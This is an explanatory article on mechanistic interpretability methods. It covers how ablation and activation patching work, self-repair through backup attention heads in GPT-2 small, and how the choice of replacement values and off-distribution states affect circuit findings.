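# Off-distribution states and self-repair when ablating or patching neural network components

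## Ablation, patching and the background needed to read them

Ablation is a way of finding out what a part of a neural network does. While the network runs, researchers replace the part's output with a value that carries no information about the input, then measure how the network's answer changes. Activation patching is similar, but the replacement is the value the part took on another input that the researcher chooses. Both are standard tools of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's internals how it computes its answers. Both rely on the seemingly safe inference that a part matters to a behaviour if removing it hurts that behaviour, and matters little if removing it does little harm.

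*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports a case that complicates that inference. It studies how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers found three attention heads, small units of the network, that write the right name, Mary, into the model's output. When they removed all three at once, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the removal on its own prompts. The preference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, about 11%, while the combined contribution of eight other heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Either the three heads were not doing what they seemed to do, or the rest of the network behaved differently without them.

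### The transformer as a sum

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The model then keeps a running vector for each token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

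The layers alternate between two kinds, attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention layer consists of several heads, and GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each. A head gives a weight to the current token and to every earlier one, and carries information from those positions to the current one. It is said to "attend to" the tokens with large weights. The usual formula for an attention layer stacks the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals a sum with one term per head, so an experimenter can replace one head's term and leave the others unchanged. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position independently of the other positions. A "component" is any part whose output an experimenter can replace separately, whether a layer, a head, a single neuron or a direction in the stream.

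To predict the next token, the model takes the stream at the last position, normalises it and compares it with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Write e for the embedding, a₁ to a₁₂ for the outputs of the attention layers, m₁ to m₁₂ for those of the MLP layers, and w for the stored vector of one candidate token. The score of that token is then

logit = (e·w + a₁·w + m₁·w + … + a₁₂·w + m₁₂·w) / σ

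The score is called a logit, and the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers usually subtract the average logit or use the difference between two logits.

The divisor σ comes from the final normalisation. In RMSNorm, it is the root mean square of the stream's entries. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the entries' mean and adds a learned constant, but the logit can still be written as a sum. As long as σ stays fixed, each component contributes separately to the logit. But σ depends on the whole stream, so changing one component slightly rescales the contributions of all the others.

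### Clean run, source run, altered run

A patching experiment needs two prompts and three passes through the network. *PatchLens* (2026), an account for non-experts, uses "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome", and "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris". In the clean run, the experimenter records the model's output on the Colosseum prompt. In the source run, they save the model's internal activations on the Eiffel Tower prompt. In the altered run, they use the Colosseum prompt again but replace the activation at one chosen layer and position with the saved Eiffel Tower activation. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. If nothing changes, *PatchLens* concludes that the information was encoded elsewhere, but the GPT-2 result puts that inference in doubt.

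The source prompt determines which information the experiment can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that activations from "The Louvre is in" change only the landmark, whereas activations from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt change only the language. Ablation is less selective because it removes everything the component had to convey about the input, by substituting zeros, an average over many inputs, or the value from an unrelated input. Substituting zeros requires no source run.

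The result of patching also depends on its direction. Putting activations from a prompt that lacks the behaviour into a run that shows it ("noising") tests whether the component is needed. Putting activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it ("denoising") tests whether the component is enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, either of which suffices to produce an output, as in a logical OR gate. Noising only one of them does nothing, because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the output. Ablation is a form of noising, so ablating one component can also fail to reveal its role when another is redundant with it.

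### Direct, indirect and total effect

An example network has three components, A, B and C, which run in that order and each add a number to the logit of the right answer. On the clean input, A adds 3, B adds 1 and C adds 0.5, so the logit is 4.5. B adds nothing without A's output, and C does not depend on A or B. An experimenter now replaces A's output with zero.

| Setting | A | B | C | Logit | Change |
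|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | |
| Direct: A at zero, B and C at their clean values | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −3 |
| Indirect: A at its clean value, B and C at the values they take without A | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Total: A at zero, B and C free to respond | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Total, in a second network where C adds 2.5 when A is missing | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2 |

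The direct effect of a component is what its own output adds to the logit when every other component keeps its normal value. In the toy network it is 3, so removing the component lowers the logit by 3 before later components respond. The total effect is the change in the logit when the experimenter alters the component and lets all later ones respond. The indirect effect is the part of that change that comes through the later components. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines all three formally. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total in the toy network because everything there is simple addition, but the sum is only approximate in a real transformer because the removal also changes σ.

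A component can have a large total effect but no direct effect. Only an output at the last token position feeds directly into the prediction, so information from earlier positions has to pass through at least one attention head to reach that position. Heads that detect something early in a sentence therefore affect the prediction only through other heads.

Papers use different names for the same patching measurement, depending on what they treat as the cause. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) treats the change of prompt as the cause and the component as a mediator, so patching one component estimates an *indirect* effect: the share of the prompt's influence that passes through it. McGrath and colleagues treat the component as the cause, so the same experiment gives its *total* effect. The second usage is more convenient for self-repair because it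 separates what the component wrote from how later components changed when it was removed.

In a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect for most prompts and layers. They explain that one might expect the total to be at least as large, because ablation removes what the layer itself adds to the logit and may also break later components that relied on its output. This happens in the first toy network, where the total loss is 4 and the direct effect is 3. But the argument assumes that later components either ignore the missing output or suffer from its absence. In the second network, C compensates for it, adding 2.5 when A is absent and only 0.5 when A is present. The total loss shrinks to 2, so an experimenter who looked only at the ablation would rank A too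 low. The total also hides B's loss of 1, which offsets half of C's gain of 2.

### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues encountered the puzzle while studying a task called indirect object identification. Each sentence mentions two people, then repeats one as the giver of an object, and the model should name the other as the receiver. The researchers generated examples from 15 templates with random first names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

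A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues described a circuit, a subset of components that they claimed carries out the behaviour. Its 26 heads fall into seven classes and roughly follow these steps. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads pass this information on and steer later heads away from the repeated name. Finally, the name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it into the output.

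To find the name movers, they used path patching, a method they introduced. They replaced one head's output at a time with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, kept every other attention head at its clean value, and recorded the change in the logit difference. This change is close to the head's direct effect, but it also includes any resulting changes in the MLP layers. Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer.head, counted from zero), had large positive contributions. When a name-mover head attends fully to a name, that name is among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

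Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to the names but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge its predictions, since the training loss is high for confident mistakes.

The circuit seemed to contain several copies of each type of head, so Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name movers they knew of to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They ran path patching again on the damaged model and found two changes that had helped preserve the answer. Heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors, and the negative name movers reduced the logit difference less than before, with 10.7 even increasing it.

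They picked eight of the newly active heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they admit was arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. These heads vary more than the name suggests. Four closely resemble ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. Heimersheim and Nanda liken name movers and backups to the inputs of an OR gate. The comparison explains why removing one at a time is misleading, but the inputs of an OR gate are interchangeable, whereas the backups do little until the name movers are gone.

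The interpretation of these results depends on the kind of ablation. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation: they replaced a head's output with its average over sentences that follow the same template but contain three different names. These sentences have the same grammar but no single plausible receiver. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, since they all share it. The researchers had also tried replacing the output with zeros and found the results noisy, perhaps because later components depend on a head's average output as a kind of constant.

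A faithfulness test can also miss backup heads. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their 26-head circuit and compared the result with the full model. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, but a cruder circuit without the backup or negative heads came at least as close to the full model, so this test gives no reason to include them. The researchers therefore added a completeness test, which requires the circuit and the full model to stay similar when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a step-by-step search for the most damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was incomplete by this stricter standard.

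The MLP layers showed a similar pattern. Removing any single layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of those layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model gave the wrong name the higher logit. This is weaker evidence of compensation than the name-mover result, because many small losses could have added up to the same drop.

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They described both the reason for the compensation and its mechanism as unclear. McGrath and colleagues later saw comparable compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for the effect, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2 small.

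The question of self-repair in language models dates from this 2022 experiment. It had precursors, such as the 2016 work cited by McGrath and colleagues, which found that layers in image classifiers often did not depend on one another. Wang and colleagues added the observation that identifiable parts of a model take on a different role when others are removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) also traces the discovery to the indirect object task.

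### Two problems that can feed each other

One way an ablation can mislead is by putting the network in an off-distribution state, a set of internal activations that it does not produce on any input it normally receives. Replacing activations with zeros is the clearest example. Later components were not trained on a stream missing a head's usual output, so if the model's answer gets much worse, the unfamiliar state may be to blame as much as the missing information. In that case, the component looks more important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer replacement activations from a second, carefully matched prompt, partly because these tend to move the model less from its normal states.

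The other problem is self-repair, in which later changes in the network make up for part of a lost direct effect, so an important component can look idle. This can happen even with ordinary replacement values. The backup heads appeared when researchers replaced activations with averages over well-formed sentences, and McGrath and colleagues saw compensation when they used activations the model had produced on other prompts. Even so, inserting a real activation from one prompt into a run on another can create a combination that no prompt produces, so a natural replacement value does not guarantee that the network's overall state is natural.

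Rushing and Nanda show how an unusual state can create apparent repair through σ, the divisor in the final normalisation. Removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, which lowers σ and so increases every remaining contribution. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which one head supplies 0.5. Removing the head should lower the logit to 14.5. If σ also falls by about 2%, the logit is scaled up to roughly 14.8, and more than half of the loss disappears although no later component behaved differently. Replacing the head's output with zeros can shift σ especially strongly, so the size of this repair depends partly on the replacement the experimenter chose.

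Self-repair can also take the network off-distribution, because once a backup head takes over, the network computes its answer by a route that it may seldom or never use on ordinary text. McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that networks compensate for a kind of ablation "that the model will never experience at inference time". A backup head that is active in the altered run could be a safeguard that also operates on some ordinary sentences where the name movers fail, or it could be a pathway that only the intervention switches on. The altered run looks the same in both cases.

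## Choosing what to put in place of a removed component

An experimenter can replace a component's output with zeros, an average, its value from another prompt, a noisy version of itself, or the constant that least harms the model's performance. Each choice removes different information, and most can also accidentally add information.

In a small example network, head P outputs either 4 or 6, equally often, and head Q always outputs the same number as P. A later component passes on the smaller of the two numbers, so the network's normal output is also 4 or 6. If an experimenter replaces only P's output, Q still outputs the right number, so losing P's information need not change the network's output, and any error comes from the replacement value.

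In the table, A(x) is the component's output on input x, and X′ is another input drawn at random from a dataset. E is the average over that dataset, π(x) is an input matched to x, and Z is noise from a normal distribution, here with three times the standard deviation of P's output. M(x) is the network's normal output, M(x, a) is its output when the component's value is a, and L measures the difference between them. In the example, L is the distance between the two numbers.

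| Replacement | Formula | P's new output | Average error | Runs per input, besides the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Mean | E[A(X′)] | 5 | 0.5 | 1, after one pass over the dataset |
| Resample | A(X′) | 4 or 6 at random | 0.5 | 2 per random draw |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | 6 in place of 4, and 4 in place of 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Gaussian noise | A(x) + Z | 4 or 6, plus noise | 1.2 | 1 per random draw |
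| Optimal | the a that minimises E[L(M(X′, a), M(X′))] | 6 or any larger number | 0 | 1, after a search that takes many runs |

P never outputs 0 or 5. Resampling always gives P a value it does output, but half the time it leaves P and Q with different numbers, such as 4 and 6, a pair no real input produces. Of these replacements, only the optimal constant, 6, leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. A constant of 100 would also leave it unchanged, although P never outputs 100, so a replacement can be harmless even if the component never produces it.

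### Zeros and averages

Zero ablation removes everything a component adds to the residual stream, including the part that is the same on every input. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, show how much that constant part can matter. They wanted to cut GPT-2 small down to the components it needs for a single task and run the result as a smaller model. They could delete a component under zero ablation, but under mean ablation they replaced it with a fixed vector that the smaller model adds to the stream on every input.

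The researchers worked from the last layer back to the first and discarded a component if ablating it changed the model's predictions by less than a set threshold, measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution lies from another). On a task of completing three-letter acronyms, zero ablation generally kept more components than mean ablation at the same threshold. With zero ablation, they could shrink the model by only about 20% before accuracy collapsed, and repeated runs gave inconsistent results. With mean ablation, they removed 33% of the parameters (excluding embeddings) and kept 100% validation accuracy with a model that had just two attention heads and all the MLP layers.

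García-Carrasco and his co-authors suggest that zeros are more likely than means to push later components off-distribution. But the mean-ablated model also keeps a constant in place of each removed component, while the zero-ablated model does not. If those constants help the model perform the task, the larger, zero-ablated circuit is the right one for someone who wants the components gone entirely.

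The information that mean ablation removes depends on the dataset. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the dataset. If P output 4 on every input in the dataset, its mean would be 4, and mean-ablating it on one of those inputs would change nothing. This is why Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names.

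Researchers must also choose between one average for the whole prompt and a separate one for each token position. A separate average preserves anything the component does at that position regardless of the words. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, computed position-by-position averages from 20,000 prompts. At the final position of the longest prompt, the average comes from that prompt alone and reveals the input it should hide, so they averaged together all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. When they used zeros, they left the first position unchanged because it holds the same padding token in every prompt, and attention heads may attend to it when nothing else in the text is relevant.

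Miller and colleagues found a case in which zero and resample ablation give different results and both are defensible. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know in advance how the model works. One such model computes, at each position, the proportion of preceding characters that are the letter x. A connection from the input gives an attention head the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling that connection changes nothing, and it seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the positions, and the connection turns out to be essential.

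Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this model to test three algorithms that search for circuits by resampling, or by an approximation to it. They treated the circuit needed under zero ablation as the correct answer, and the algorithms seemed to miss part of it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections instead of whole components, then tested all three against the circuit needed under resampling, which each recovered perfectly. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task, and researchers decide this when they choose an ablation, often without noticing.

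### A value from a random input

The best-known case for resampling comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method for testing explanations of a network's behaviour. The researcher first states which parts of the network compute which intermediate results. The algorithm then replaces activations in every way the explanation allows. For example, if a head is supposed to check whether a number exceeds 3, its output on 5 should be interchangeable with its output on 8. The algorithm gives supposedly irrelevant parts activations from random inputs. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

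Redwood Research starts from the idea that if a component is irrelevant, its particular output on the current input has no bearing on the behaviour, though later components may need that output to fall in its usual range. This is more plausible than claiming that nothing ever uses the output, since replacing it with enormous numbers would wreck almost any real network. Resampling tests the more plausible claim directly, because it keeps the usual range of values and breaks only their link to the current input.

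Replacing an output with zero or an average, by contrast, tests a slightly different model from the one under study. Redwood Research objects that such replacements push the model off-distribution in an unprincipled way, have unpredictable effects on measured performance, and remove variation. In the example, a constant 5 removes the variation in P's output, even though a later component might depend on receiving sometimes 4 and sometimes 6.

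Resampling can still produce the pair (4, 6), and causal scrubbing only partly prevents this. It takes the activations for all the irrelevant inputs to a given component from the same random donor. If P and Q are both irrelevant under the explanation, they get (4, 4) or (6, 6). If only P is irrelevant, P takes its value from the donor while Q keeps a value that fits the original input, so the two can differ.

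Li and Janson's more basic objection is that a donor's activation carries information of its own. They distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the current input, from spoofing, the insertion of misleading information. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs, each with its own label, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If that component's information were missing, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. Every activation in that run could be normal, so checking for off-distribution states would not reveal the problem. The other form of spoofing is the mismatch between P and Q, where the inserted information contradicts the information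 still in the rest of the network.

This objection matters less for causal scrubbing than for measurements of importance. If a component is irrelevant, a misleading value from it should do no more harm than a missing one. But when researchers use the size of the damage to measure a component's importance, resampling can inflate the result.

### Matched inputs and noise

Counterfactual ablation takes its donor from a matched prompt, which limits contradictions because the two prompts share most of their tokens. But someone has to design the pairs, which Li and Janson argue takes ingenuity for each new task and may be impossible for broader behaviours. They also note that the replacement still depends on the current input, so it may carry information that the ablation should remove. In the small network, a matched input that switches 4 and 6 makes P and Q disagree every time, while one that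 leaves P's value unchanged does not test P.

Gaussian noise needs no matched input, but it leaves some of the original information intact. If P outputs 4 or 6 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, guessing 6 when the noisy output exceeds 5 and 4 otherwise is still right about 63% of the time. Redwood Research adds that noise may have no effect when activations are much larger than the noise.

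Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, directly compared noise with matched inputs. They used a form of denoising, in which they corrupted a prompt and then restored activations from the clean run. They corrupted the prompt either by adding noise to the embeddings of its key tokens, with three times the embeddings' standard deviation, or by swapping those tokens for similar ones. Here the noise is added at the input, so it reaches every component that depends on those tokens.

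One experiment on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, used 145 pairs of factual prompts. It restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. Under noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with an earlier hypothesis that the model recalls facts in its middle MLP layers. With matched prompts, the peak was barely noticeable. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher under noise than with matched prompts.

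Zhang and Nanda also returned to indirect object identification, with 500 prompts in which they altered the second mention of the repeated name, either by swapping names or by adding noise. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they showed the same pattern with the names reversed. After noise, they divided their attention more evenly, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 after noise, apparently because the noise had disrupted more than the information those heads carry. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that the head helps detect the repeated name.

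Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that noise always exaggerates, since matched inputs gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J. They recommend matched inputs wherever possible and noise only where no suitable tokens exist. But a matched input can miss important components. They missed most of the three name movers when they altered only the second mention of the repeated name, although almost every variant of the method found all three when they altered the first mention and the other name.

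### The constant that does the least harm

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. They ask how well the model could perform on a task without any of the component's information about the input. The replacement therefore must not depend on the input, and among all such replacements they choose the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to its normal ones. A value drawn at random, independently of the input, can't do better on average, because it amounts to using different constants on different runs, and none of them beats the best constant. If another input-independent method does more damage, Li and Janson attribute the excess entirely to spoofing.

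Optimal ablation generalises mean ablation. The mean is the best constant if later computation is linear in the component's output and the loss is squared error. In the small network, 5 would be the best constant under that loss if the later component added P and Q. It takes the smaller of the two instead, which is not linear, so the best constant is 6 or above. There is no formula for the best constant in real networks, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

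One study compared six replacements on the indirect object task, ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in turn. "Counterfactual mean" replaces a component's output with its average over matched inputs, as Wang and colleagues did. Loss is the KL divergence between the full and ablated models' predictions.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
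|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Apart from zero ablation, the methods rank components by importance in a fairly similar order, but the amount of damage varies. Optimal and counterfactual ablation nearly agree on the damage from removing a typical component, but the average loss is more than eight times higher under counterfactual ablation, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference.

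The gap persists when researchers ablate many components at once. Li and Janson searched for the best circuit of 1,000 connections under each method and ablated everything outside it. With optimal constants, the loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. Much of the damage under the older methods therefore came from the replacement values rather than from losing the ablated connections.

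They also repeated the factual-recall experiment in GPT-2 XL with an optimal constant in place of the subject's embeddings. The probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7%. Noise, which leaves part of the subject's information intact, reduced it only to 12.3%. Restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% under noise. For groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7%, compared with 7.0% under noise. Noise therefore made the difference between layers smaller here, but for Zhang and Nanda's MLP layers it gave a sharper peak than matched prompts did. Its bias has no fixed direction that researchers could correct for.

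Optimal ablation can understate a component's importance when other components can compensate for its loss. In the small network, it assigns no importance to either P or Q, because both hold the same number, but removing both would leave the network unable to tell 4 from 6. More generally, the search favours any constant that later components handle well, possibly including one that activates backup heads, so a low loss does not show that the component is idle.

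The search also takes a lot of compute, and the best constants change whenever the set of ablated components changes. Every candidate circuit would therefore need a new search, so Li and Janson could not use optimal ablation with algorithms that test connections one by one.

### How far circuit scores depend on the choice

Miller and colleagues examined seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then tested how much the procedure matters for Wang and colleagues' circuit, which had scored 87% under mean ablation.

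Using resampled values instead of means systematically lowered the score. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised it so much that the median passed 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. The score also rose with the number of sentences Miller and colleagues averaged over. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name.

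Scores can also vary widely between prompts, which an average doesn't show. Under a procedure close to the original one, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few extreme scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit is well defined only together with the ablation used to test it. If one paper reports a score of 87% and another reports 70%, the difference may be due more to the replacements they used than to the circuits.

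More recent work still uses more than one replacement. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. To find the important components, they used matched prompts, as Zhang and Nanda recommend, along with two methods that estimate the effect of patching without a separate run for each component. To test the resulting circuits, they replaced activations with zeros instead. To account for the general damage that zeros cause, they also removed random sets of components with the same number of heads and MLP layers as the circuit.

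Circuits made of heads and MLP layers recurred across prompts but were barely specific to a task. With one of the two search methods, a typical prompt's circuit shared 88.6% of its components with the circuit for the task as a whole. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. With the other search method, the difference was 5.4 points.

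Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and report that their conclusions still hold, so the findings are unlikely to result only from replacing activations with zeros. The agreement is weaker evidence about whether later components compensate for the removal, since they can do so under both methods. Comparing the circuit with random sets of components helps only if removing those sets disturbs the residual stream about as much as removing the circuit does, and matching the number and type of components does not guarantee that.

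### Matching the replacement to the question

Replacing a component's output with zeros suits an engineer who wants to know whether a model can run without that component. Miller and colleagues also recommend zeros to researchers who want a circuit for indirect object identification to include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all. Replacing the output with its mean over sentences that all call for a name would leave that part of the computation in place. This is an advantage when the question is only how the model chooses between the names. Using the mean also takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

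Resampling is the stricter test of a claim that a component is irrelevant, because performance must hold up even when the component's output is misleading. If performance drops, however, the cause could be either the loss of the original information or the misleading information that replaced it. A matched input is better for following one piece of information through the network, provided the researcher tries more than one way of matching. Optimal ablation gives the lowest loss that any input-independent replacement can achieve, so it is the best guide to how much worse the model performs when a component's information is removed and the rest of the network can still respond.

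Noise is the hardest replacement to justify. Its main appeal was that it works without matched prompts, but so do mean activations, activations from random prompts, and optimal constants.

If resources allow, trying a second replacement can help explain the first result. If zeros do far more damage than the mean, probably either the component's constant output matters or its absence disrupts later components. If resampling does far more damage than the mean, the donors are probably introducing misleading information.

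## Checking whether the altered state occurs in normal operation, and whether it matters

A replacement value can be ordinary and still put the network in a state that no input produces, as when P outputs 4 while Q outputs 6. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that for most shapes of activation space, some swaps of coordinates between natural states must have this result. In the paper's simplest case, the activations that a network produces for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. With the disc's centre as the origin, one input gives the activation (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first activation with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r). Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41% greater than the maximum for any activation in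 the class.

Many swaps stay inside the disc, such as one that combines (r/2, 0) with (0, r/2). But some swaps will produce a point outside the region unless the region contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. A region that does contain every combination and is also convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

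The proof doesn't show how often or how far interventions move activations outside their normal distribution in a real network, so Grant and colleagues measured this for three common methods. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' average activations to an activation from one group, to make it resemble those of the other group. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation into a few active features and rebuilds it from them, and experimenters can run the model on the rebuilt version. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in activation space carry a chosen variable, then replaces only the part of the activation along those directions with its value from another input.

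Grant and colleagues tested the first two methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model. They paired each altered activation with the natural one it should reproduce, then compared the two sets using earth mover's distance, roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. For all three methods, the distance exceeded a baseline computed from natural activations alone. They do not conclude that earlier results from these methods are wrong, because an unusual state matters only if what is unusual about it affects later layers.

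### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence from natural states harmless if it does not affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in ways the experiment may not reveal. The clearest harmless case is a divergence in the null-space of a weight matrix W, the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0. Adding such a vector to an activation h does not change the matrix's output, because W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.

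Suppose a layer reads two numbers and outputs their sum, so W = (1 1), and both numbers lie between 0 and 3 on every natural input. The activation (2, 1) gives 3. Adding (5, −5) gives (7, −4), which is far outside the natural range, but the output is still 3. Now suppose the layer has a second unit that adds to the sum the amount by which the first number exceeds 4, or zero if it doesn't. This unit adds zero on every natural input, but on (7, −4) it adds 3, which raises the output to 6. The same change is harmless in the first layer and pernicious in the second, although the altered activation is equally far from the natural ones in both.

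The definition extends from one matrix to any later computation ψ, such as all the remaining layers. For a set X of activations, the behavioural null-space is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the researcher's claim. Adding (5, −5) in the first layer does not affect the claim that the layer computes a sum, but it would mislead someone measuring the first number's contribution, which rises from 2 to 7. A researcher who wants to show that later layers ignore a direction has to push activations along it, even if no input moves them that way. Grant and colleagues argue that, for this reason, no complete list of harmless divergences can hold for every claim.

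A hidden pathway is any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations in a given context but becomes active and influences behaviour under an intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate it with a small network that reads four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three units, each of which outputs zero if its formula is negative:

- Unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- Unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
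- Unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. To turn B into A, mean-difference patching adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
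| B, second input | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A inputs | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both patches change the answer to A, as intended. The first works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates, while the second works through unit 1, as the first A input does. Grant and colleagues propose moving the patched activation to the nearest weighted average of natural A activations. The answer then no longer changes to A, which they take as confirmation that divergence had caused the success. But for both patches, the nearest such point is the average of the two A inputs' activations, which the network does not classify as A. The correction therefore also removes the second patch's success, which came through an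 ordinary unit. The example also matters for mean ablation, because it shows that a class's average activation may not behave like a member of the class.

A hidden pathway can also affect an answer that the experiment doesn't test. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context-dependent signal. After the first patch, the network switches to C once the signal exceeds 0.75, although no natural input gives C at a signal below 1. An experimenter who tried only weaker signals would miss the switch, and trying every possible context is infeasible.

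### The dispute over patching a single direction

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already described how patching one direction can succeed through a hidden pathway. To patch along a unit vector v, an experimenter projects the activations from prompts A and B onto v, which gives p_A and p_B, and adds (p_A − p_B)v to B's activation. This can change the output as intended only if the two activations differ along v and changing B's activation along v can affect the output.

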